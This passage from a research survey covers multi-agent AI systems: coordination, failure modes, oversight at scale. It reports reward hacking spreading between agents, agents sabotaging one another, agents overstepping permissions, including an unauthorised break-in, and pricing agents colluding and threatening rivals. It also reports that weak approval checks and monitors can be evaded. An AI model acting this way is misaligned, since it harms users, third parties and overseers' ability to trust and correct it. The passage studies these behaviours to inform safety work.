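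The enzyme search in section 4 would probably fail this check. A group of agents could hire people to run the laboratory tests, but the search also relied on experts to choose what to look for.

The condition about objectives is harder to apply. Read strictly, it excludes every supervised group, since a person sets a supervised agent's goal. A looser reading would let a person state the overall goal in a sentence, as long as the agents set all the smaller goals. This looser reading fits better with a definition based on ability. An employee who never chooses the company's aims may still be able to do any job in it. Similarly, a group of agents that starts choosing its own aims has become more independent, but not necessarily more capable.

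### How anyone could tell

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents may have no owner or release date, and people may not immediately recognise it as a general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues propose detecting one by looking at what the network can do, how fast its abilities are growing, and how the agents are connected.

The most direct evidence would be a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. A proper test gives each member the whole group's budget, for the reasons in section 3. However, this criterion doesn't count the ability to pass each task to the right member. Suppose a network can do 48 of 50 kinds of task and its best member can do 40, but at least one member can do each of 47 of the 48 alone. By the criterion, the group has added just one kind of task, yet someone using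 the network can get eight more kinds done than with the best single agent. A tester should report both numbers.

Testers could also track the hardest tasks that the most capable groups complete, and how often new combinations of agents lead to new abilities. Better models would let groups complete harder tasks even if working together added nothing, so the useful figure is the ratio between groups and single agents. Suppose single agents can manage 40-hour tasks and groups can manage 80-hour tasks. At the doubling rate that METR measured, single agents will reach about 400 hours in a year. If groups reach 800 hours, their advantage will still be twofold, but if they reach 4,000, it will be tenfold, which means something about the network has improved as well.

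A monitor could use the record of which agents exchange messages to find groups worth testing. It could draw each agent as a point and each exchange as a line, then search for lasting clusters whose members communicate much more with each other than with outsiders. Tomašev and colleagues call such clusters "intelligence cores". The name is slightly misleading, because the agents that run a company's payroll might also form a dense, stable cluster. Somebody would still have to test what the cluster can do. On an open network, there may be no one who has the complete record.

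Tomašev and colleagues add that there may be no single moment when a network of agents becomes generally intelligent. If so, people monitoring the network would learn more by tracking how its capabilities change than by waiting for it to cross a threshold.

### Tipping into coordination

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a sudden onset might work. It begins with a game between two agents that share a resource, such as a file that only one should edit at a time. Each agent chooses to go or defer, and the payoffs are as follows.

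| | Partner goes | Partner defers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goes | −1 each | 6 for the agent, 2 for the partner |
| Agent defers | 2 for the agent, 6 for the partner | 3 each |

If both agents flip a coin, they average 2.5 points each. If they always take opposite roles, they average 4. If both defer, they get 3 each, but then either could score more by going. So the agents need a signal to determine who should go.

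In the model, every agent carries a record of its past choices, which its partner can see imperfectly. An agent goes if its record seems to lean further towards going than its partner's, and otherwise defers. The choice then becomes part of its record, while older choices fade. Suppose one agent happens to go slightly more often than the rest. Its partners begin to defer to it, so it goes more often still. Whether such a difference grows depends on what Puelma Touzel calls the social loop gain. For a single kind of task, it is

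Λ = (2β/γ) × η × ((1 − ρ)/σ) × u

Here β sets how strongly choices change the record, and γ sets how fast the record fades. The parameter η is how well agents interpret what they observe, and σ is how noisy those observations are. The correlation ρ between the records of paired agents is 0 if the platform pairs them at random and approaches −1 if it pairs agents from opposite ends of the ranking. The parameter u is the strength of the convention that links records to roles. Small differences between agents fade if Λ is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until the population has split into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer.

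For example, let β/γ be 2 and u be 1, with random pairing. An agent that looks at its partner's record once has an η of about 0.4. If σ is 2, Λ is 0.8 and no lasting roles form. If the platform's operator makes the records easier to read, so that σ falls to 1.5, Λ rises to 1.07 and roles emerge. Pairing agents from opposite ends of the ranking would also work, because it would double Λ from 0.8 to 1.6. Neither change alters the agents, so testing each one alone would give the same results before and after.

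Very weak agents can't form roles even with the best pairing. When u is 1, forming roles requires η to be greater than σγ/4β, a threshold Puelma Touzel calls a cognitive floor. In the example, the floor is 0.25. It rises with the noise level, σ, so clearer communication would lower it.

A real population would have many kinds of task, each with its own convention. If the conventions differ enough in strength, roles appear in one kind of task after another, and a monitor can follow them. If the conventions are equally strong, all the roles appear at once. Roles can also appear in one kind of task and then, after a long delay, in all the others at once, so a quiet period doesn't prove that the process has ended.

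Variation among the agents' records may give a warning even before the first roles appear. It grows in proportion to 1/(1 − Λ), so it is 5 times its lowest level when Λ is 0.8 and 20 times when Λ is 0.95. To measure it, a monitor needs access to many agents' records, which the operator has little incentive to provide.

Puelma Touzel supports the model with mathematics and simulations, and reports no experiment on language-model agents. Several of its assumptions lack evidence:

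- Agents present their records honestly. An agent that exaggerated its record would win easy points until it met another that also insisted on going, so honesty is plausible, but Puelma Touzel does not prove that it would last.
- Conventions overlap very little, and agents never invent new ones.
- There are separate limits on the strength of each convention and on their total strength. The model imposes these limits and does not derive them.
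- The random changes in agents' records are equally large in every direction and do not depend on β. The early warning relies on this, though the threshold at Λ = 1 does not.
- Agents depart from the best choice in the way that standard models of people do, by misreading signals. Language models make other kinds of mistakes, which nobody can yet describe so simply.

The step from roles to general intelligence is a bigger assumption than any of these. Puelma Touzel treats the coordinated population as the kind of group that patchwork AGI would require. But crossing the threshold only raises the average score in the game from 2.5 towards 4, and the model doesn't measure how many kinds of task the population can do. Agents could divide into coders and reviewers and still be unable to plan a school timetable. The threshold also matters less for groups like Cursor's, where the developer assigns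 the roles from the start.

An experiment could test much of this. Puelma Touzel suggests using language-model agents with lasting memories, tasks that reward complementary roles, and a platform that controls how clearly the agents can see one another's standing. The experimenter would raise Λ slowly and watch for roles to appear. Giving the population a broad set of unfamiliar tasks before and after Λ crosses the threshold would also test whether coordination makes it more general.

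## What goes wrong between agents that share a goal?

Agents with settled roles can still misread those roles, fail to share useful facts or skip a check, even when they all serve one principal and work on one task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) listed such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* after reading what groups of agents wrote as they worked.

The researchers collected 1,642 traces, each the full record of a group's attempt at a task, from seven programs for running groups of agents. Expert annotators began with 150 traces and no preset list of failures. They named each problem they found and revised the names as they read more. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and tightened the definitions, until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model classified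 the larger collection after the researchers had tested it against the human labels. The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

| Where the failure lies | Kinds of failure | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the group | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring a role; repeating finished steps; losing earlier parts of the conversation; not knowing when to stop | 44% |
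| Dealings between agents | Restarting a conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 32% |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | 24% |

One of the seven programs, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as its chief executive, product officer and programmers. In some runs, the product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent, although its role didn't allow this. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the last word, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and requests.

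Another group of agents failed to share information while trying to get contact details from a phone app. The supervising agent told a second agent to log in with an email address. The second agent had read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. The login failed, and the supervisor never asked why. It gave up after several more attempts.

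The verifier for a chess program confirmed that the code compiled, but it didn't play a game or check the program against the rules of chess, so the finished program accepted illegal moves.

The most common failure in groups of agents is repeating finished steps, which accounts for about 16% of failures. Ignoring a role and withholding information each account for less than 2%. A single agent can also repeat finished steps, so we can't tell from these shares how many of the failures come from working in a group.

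The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later work suggests that better models still have the problem. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests 11 models from seven providers on problems where two agents each see only part of the information. The pairs fell short of the upper bound set by agents working alone. They made mistakes in establishing common ground, asking for missing information, combining it with what they had, and working out the answer again. A simple fix helped, which suggests that the agents could reason well enough but communicated badly.

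Written roles and procedures reduce design failures, but agents still misjudge one another, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well agents track what other agents know and intend. Training has had modest effects so far, at least on small models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that were trained to share what they knew. The proportion of their conversations with a coordination failure, under Cemri and colleagues' categories, fell from 67.8% to 62.0%.

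Lists of failures also tend to leave out cases where groups make the same mistakes and still succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often that happens.

### When safety is nobody's job

A group of agents can also deliver working software that treats people worse than software one of the agents would have written alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks on which Shen and colleagues had already found this difference, so its results are better evidence of how the difference arises than of how common it is.

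In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14, so a program that stays within budget misses at least half the cases. Catching 27 of the 28 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents know both goals and have to decide how much to compromise on each. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that their program catches.

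In one version of the experiment, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a project-manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The coders shared a set of files but couldn't message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, typically running each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. All the agents in a group used the same model.

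With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the group's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. A second task did not show the same pattern of stronger models making worse groups. In that task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half the articles were misinformation, including most of the popular ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

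Groups of eleven or twelve agents also wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the groups' proposals scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent's. The gap was smaller with most of the other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone because someone else might deal with it. Psychologists described this in the 1960s to explain why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency. To look for it in agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every transcript. The model recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data and whether any had noticed that the program missed sepsis cases. It also recorded whether those that noticed tried to fix the problem, said that another agent should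 fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing. The model had to support each label with a quotation.

Agents in groups were less likely to run the finished program. On average, an agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the ordinary groups' runs on the sepsis task. It is reasonable for each coder to keep to its own module, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' files uninvited can do damage. But when all eight coders do this, none of them takes responsibility for the finished program.

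Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than groups on the sepsis task. A statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and attempted fixes reduced the difference to about 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. These three behaviours therefore seem to account for 84% of the gap.

That percentage is uncertain because Srinivasan and colleagues decided which runs used a group, but not which runs included a test. A cautious agent may both test more and treat more patients, in which case an effect of caution would be attributed to testing. The annotating model also had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels despite the quotations. Diffusion of responsibility is still a good explanation of the sepsis result, but it is at best a partial explanation of the news result, where the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

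### Why a safety lead helped more than discussion

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the groups behave as a single agent would. In one version, the project manager named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program's safety and could edit any file. In another, the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and every coder received it. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary group, in percentage points.

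| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a group | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was assigned to review the whole program and had the authority to change it. A group chat lets agents report problems but doesn't assign any agent to look for them. The chat's effect on the sepsis task ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6, so a developer can't rely on it.

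Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either. Reviewers approved or rejected one module at a time, but some failures appear only when the modules run together. Srinivasan and colleagues also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but the results were no better, perhaps because a reviewer could ask for changes but wasn't in charge of the outcome. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. If agents hold back because others might act, they still have that reason when eight of them share the same duty.

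The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules, so that the program treated more patients. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and those behaviours explain only 6% of its benefit on the sepsis task. That would explain why it added some benefit beyond that of a safety lead.

The remedy worked less well on the news task, where a safety lead alone made almost no difference and the combination still left about a third of the gap. A higher score isn't always better, because a program can score 100% by treating every patient regardless of the budget. A hospital that cared more about its budget might prefer the ordinary group's program. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed for the range of scores that single agents produced, and on the sepsis task the combination scored near the top of that range. It is unknown whether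 it would do so with models from other companies.

### How cheating spreads

The ordinary sepsis groups usually failed to notice the harm. Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied "reward hacking", in which agents earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered every experiment, recording its design, sample size and predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

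Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code that treated the test's inputs as a special case, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

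Vaid then put agents into groups of 4 and 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents that saw another member's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These percentages don't prove that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on the same easy problem would tend to cheat even if they never saw one another's code. Vaid therefore gave fresh copies of each model the same problems and the same rule, but planted different records. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of copies that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Nothing else changed, so the record must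 have caused the increase.

Luna's cheating rate started at 44% in groups, compared with 7% for agents working alone. The difference probably came from a sentence in the group instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than from working in a group. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In groups with an empty record and without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

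An accepted cheat might spread because agents take the label as permission, or because the code shows them a method they didn't know. Vaid found evidence for both. Telling agents in one added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But 68% of agents still copied the cheat, even though they knew it had been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Catching cheats therefore solves only part of the problem if other agents can still read them.

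Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. When the record carried no labels, a chat message from an honest agent about the faulty test reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated despite a warning. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the group before it accepts the code.

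The habit also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Most of the habit therefore stayed in the first agent's context, so starting a fresh agent for each problem might be an easy way to limit it.

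To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. No code was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, the cheating rate was 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% in networks where they posted warnings.

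The contrast between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of causation than the planted records, because Vaid planted one cheater but didn't otherwise choose which agents had a cheating neighbour. Seeing honest work fail may also have led agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest agents fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks that worked on a second problem cheated.

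Models also differ widely in how they respond to cheating. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is still unknown how often a first cheat arises in ordinary use, or whether other kinds of misconduct spread in the same way.

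In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated without permission and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one contributing cause was that agents adopted goals from one another.

Vaid and Srinivasan et al. each tested the same models as single agents and in groups, so the differences came from what the agents were asked to do and what they could see. Good conduct measured in a single agent does not carry over unchanged to a group. The size of the change is hard to predict, because Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. To know how a group will behave, a developer has to test that group with the roles, shared files and acceptance rules it will have when deployed.

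## What goes wrong between agents that serve different people?

An agent can do exactly what its principal asks and still leave that principal worse off, because other agents are doing the same for theirs. Unlike the groups in section 6, agents that negotiate over a hotel room or draw on a computing budget shared by ten researchers may have no common task, and often nobody is in charge of all of them.

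*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents want the same outcome but act in ways that don't fit together. In conflict, they have different goals and reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, usually in secret and in ways that harm others.

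Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with a driving test. They trained one model to move right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to move left, following the Indian convention. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable models to miscoordinate less, but conflict and collusion may get worse.

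Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of one Claude model. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Only one language could win, but the agents could have avoided the sabotage by asking a person to choose. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

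Hammond and colleagues use German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, as their example of collusion. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with some competition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a rise of roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

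### Ten agents and a shared cost

Agents that serve different people can come into conflict without trying to sabotage each other. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user benefits, but if every assistant does this, nobody can find a table.

Suppose ten agents each serve a different principal, and each can take an action that benefits its own principal by 1 but does a total harm of 3, shared equally among all ten principals. The agent's own principal bears only 0.3 of the harm, so that principal has a net gain of 0.7 from the action.

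| Other agents that act | Result for a principal whose agent acts | Result for a principal whose agent refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| 9 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

Acting is better by 0.7 in every row, so a faithful agent acts. If all ten act, each principal ends up 2 worse off than if none had acted. The incentive to act depends on how many principals share the cost. With only two principals, each would bear a cost of 1.5 and neither agent would act. A single agent serving all ten principals wouldn't act either, because it would weigh the full cost of 3 against the gain of 1.

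A fee of more than 0.7 would stop the action. But a fee of 0.8 would still allow an action that was worth 2 to one principal and harmed the group by 3. A fee of 2.7, equal to the harm to the other nine principals, would allow only actions worth more than 3 to that principal. Somebody has to identify the agents that acted and collect the money, and section 9 discusses the taxes and identity rules this might involve.

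A quota is simpler because nobody has to put a price on the harm. A quota of zero prevents the loss of 2 each but also blocks the rare action that is worth 5 to somebody. If the quota allows one action a day and agents can sell their turns, the agent with the valuable action can buy a turn, and the group gains 2.

Repeated dealings can lead agents to refrain without a fee or quota. Suppose the ten agents meet every day, and all refrain unless someone acted the day before. If one agent acts, everyone acts the next day and then goes back to refraining. An agent that acts gains 0.7 today but loses 2 tomorrow, so refraining is better for any agent that thinks the chance of another day is above 35%. The agents must be able to see that someone acted, though, and one careless agent leaves all of them worse off the next day.

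Agents could also pay each other not to act. If the other nine each paid 0.1, the tenth would receive 0.9 for giving up 0.7, and each of the nine would avoid losing 0.3. But an agent might then threaten to act just to get paid. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that methods for teaching agents to use such incentives had worked only with fairly simple learning programs, not with language models.

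Repeated interaction alone has not been enough to keep agents cooperating in tests. In the GovSim simulations (Piatti et al., described in Hammond et al.), language-model agents repeatedly drew on a shared resource, such as fish in a lake. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Anthropic saw a similar failure in 2026, when its agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, checking up to 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Such flooding tends to be worse when the agents are copies of one model, because they all arrive at the same tactic at once.

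### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

In the arithmetic above, using a single agent for all ten principals avoids the problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how much difference this makes in four simulated settings with 77 scenarios. It used requests that current models could handle for one user, so that any shortfall would come from coordination. The separate agents could exchange messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.

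| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers try to merge code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
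| A group orders food or books a trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often | – |

The separate agents achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value in the computing setting when they couldn't exchange messages. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages than with them. The gap between one shared agent and separate agents depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93% of the time as one shared agent and 57% as separate agents when patients' details arrived over several calls.

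Selfishness explains less of this than one might expect from the arithmetic. As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility described in section 6. In the food and travel setting, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Many agents placed the order before the message reached them.

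GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well overall even when one researcher's agent has killed a colleague's job.

Paliskara and colleagues found fixes that let users keep their own agents. In the computing setting, they added an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. This helped at every group size, even when the extra agent could only give advice. When it was instructed to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users did better than with the single shared agent. For food and travel, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, 73% honoured the request with this block, compared with 46% without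 it. Adding notes on individual items and acknowledgements from their owners raised this to 79%, though that gain could be due to chance.

At the clinic, a few standing instructions, such as not sending an urgent patient to a waiting list, raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%. That is higher than the shared agent's 84%, but Paliskara and colleagues tried these instructions only on separate agents, and the shared agent might have improved with them too.

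### What a shared agent costs its users

These scores measure results for the group and leave out what users give up by sharing an agent. Whoever writes the shared agent's instructions decides whose deadline matters most. In the computing setting, the best plan for the group may give nothing to the researcher whose jobs are least valuable. A personal agent would at least argue for that researcher, who can't leave a shared agent for another one without losing access to the budget.

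The shared agent also depends on what users tell it. The simulated researchers described their deadlines in prepared messages, but real researchers would soon learn that exaggerating helps them. One operator would also see everyone's requests, including the medical details of every patient at the clinic.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects this kind of power to concentrate in a few platforms. Each would govern its own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes across platforms. Baronchelli prefers to divide the power among several institutions, as markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by the outcome can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

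Separate agents also create a fairness problem, because some are better than others. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. In some runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 in one run with the stronger model and $38 in another with the weaker one. People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and they rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did.

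Where the fixes work, separate agents under common rules look like the better arrangement. The owner of the computing budget would still set the rules, without deciding every request. But this requires an owner, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have no one to appoint a lead or enforce a rule.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

Economists call collusion explicit when competitors communicate about it and tacit when they only respond to one another's behaviour. Much of the current work on tacit collusion between AI systems goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put pricing programs in a simulated market where each repeatedly set its price. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of each one's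 long-run reward. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of competitors.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 at a low one, and a shop that undercuts the other earns 14 that day. If the rival responds with two days of low prices, the shop that undercut gains 4 on the first day and loses 8 over the next two. A shop that looks ahead therefore keeps its price high. The same mechanism kept the ten agents from overusing their shared resource, but here it makes customers pay higher prices.

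Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found that agents built on language models also reach high prices without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how far prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that regulators may therefore have to examine an agent's instructions and reasoning as well as its code and prices.

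A company that tunes its agents may make collusion more likely, even if it has no wish to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with optimised instructions kept prices steadier and shared profits more evenly than ordinary agents. They also did so in markets that were not used in the tuning.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Pairs of similar, patient agents sustained high prices, as expected from the arithmetic, since an agent that cares only about today would take the 14. Introducing differences between the agents generally weakened the collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. The agents also responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion, whereas Q-learning programs can't read instructions.

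Blocking communication is not enough to stop agents from colluding. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents the same costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Monitoring messages can catch explicit collusion, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns against training agents not to trigger the monitor, since they may learn to collude in less visible ways.

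Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the remedies for these failures conflict, because training agents to cooperate may make them more willing to collude, while training them to resist exploitation may make them ruthless. In a simulated business contest, Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

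### Whether well-behaved agents lose out

A developer could try to train all its agents to show restraint. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that this restraint might not last. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten keep going and return with a full catch. The next time, fewer boats are likely to turn back. The laws, norms and reputations that give people reasons for restraint are mostly missing for agents so far, so agents that behave well may lose out to those that don't.

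The speed of such a shift depends on how much misconduct pays and how quickly users respond. Suppose a tenth of agents are unscrupulous and earn 110 a month while the others earn 100. If users' switching raises the ratio of unscrupulous to honest agents by 10% each month, the two kinds will be about equally common after 23 months. But if unscrupulous agents also face a 10% chance each month of a fine of 200, their average earnings fall to 90 and the shift reverses. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

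The best reply comes from a debate about whether AI systems evolve as animals do. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry points out in a separate essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that a deployed model's spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. A fishing captain keeps the profit from the catch and can buy a second boat, but an agent's profit goes to its principal, and its developer decides how the next version will behave. Anthropic exercised this control when it removed the training behind the cartels.

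This is a good reason to doubt that agents will become selfish just by competing. It is a weaker answer to Bariach and Law, because developers have to sell their agents, and customers may prefer the ones that get better deals. The employees in Project Deal didn't notice when their agents did worse, which suggests that ordinary users might be slow to switch. A company that compares the results of thousands of purchases would notice much sooner. In the example of the ten agents, everyone loses even though none of them is unscrupulous.

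## How can a few people supervise thousands of agents?

The agents in the Navier–Stokes run sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. At ten seconds per message, reading them all would take 7,500 hours, so about 85 people would have had to read without pause for the whole run. The messages were probably only a small part of the 130 billion tokens the agents wrote. Adults read about 5.3 tokens per second, according to *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who supervise several agents at once. At that speed, reading all the output during the run would have taken about 77,000 people.

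Even a single agent is hard to follow. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens per second, six to nine times as fast as people read. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that one person already struggles to supervise one agent, and that the problem becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many.

Reading everything wouldn't reveal every problem either. The pricing agents in section 7 matched one another's prices through a public list, so no single message had to mention an agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that nobody can see such patterns from any one participant's position. If 85 people each read a different part of the record, every part might look harmless.

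### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. If 10,000 agents each asked one question an hour and each answer took ten seconds, 28 people would have to answer questions full time, and they would probably stop reading the questions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure proves little on its own, because most of the requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would approve too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more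 requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

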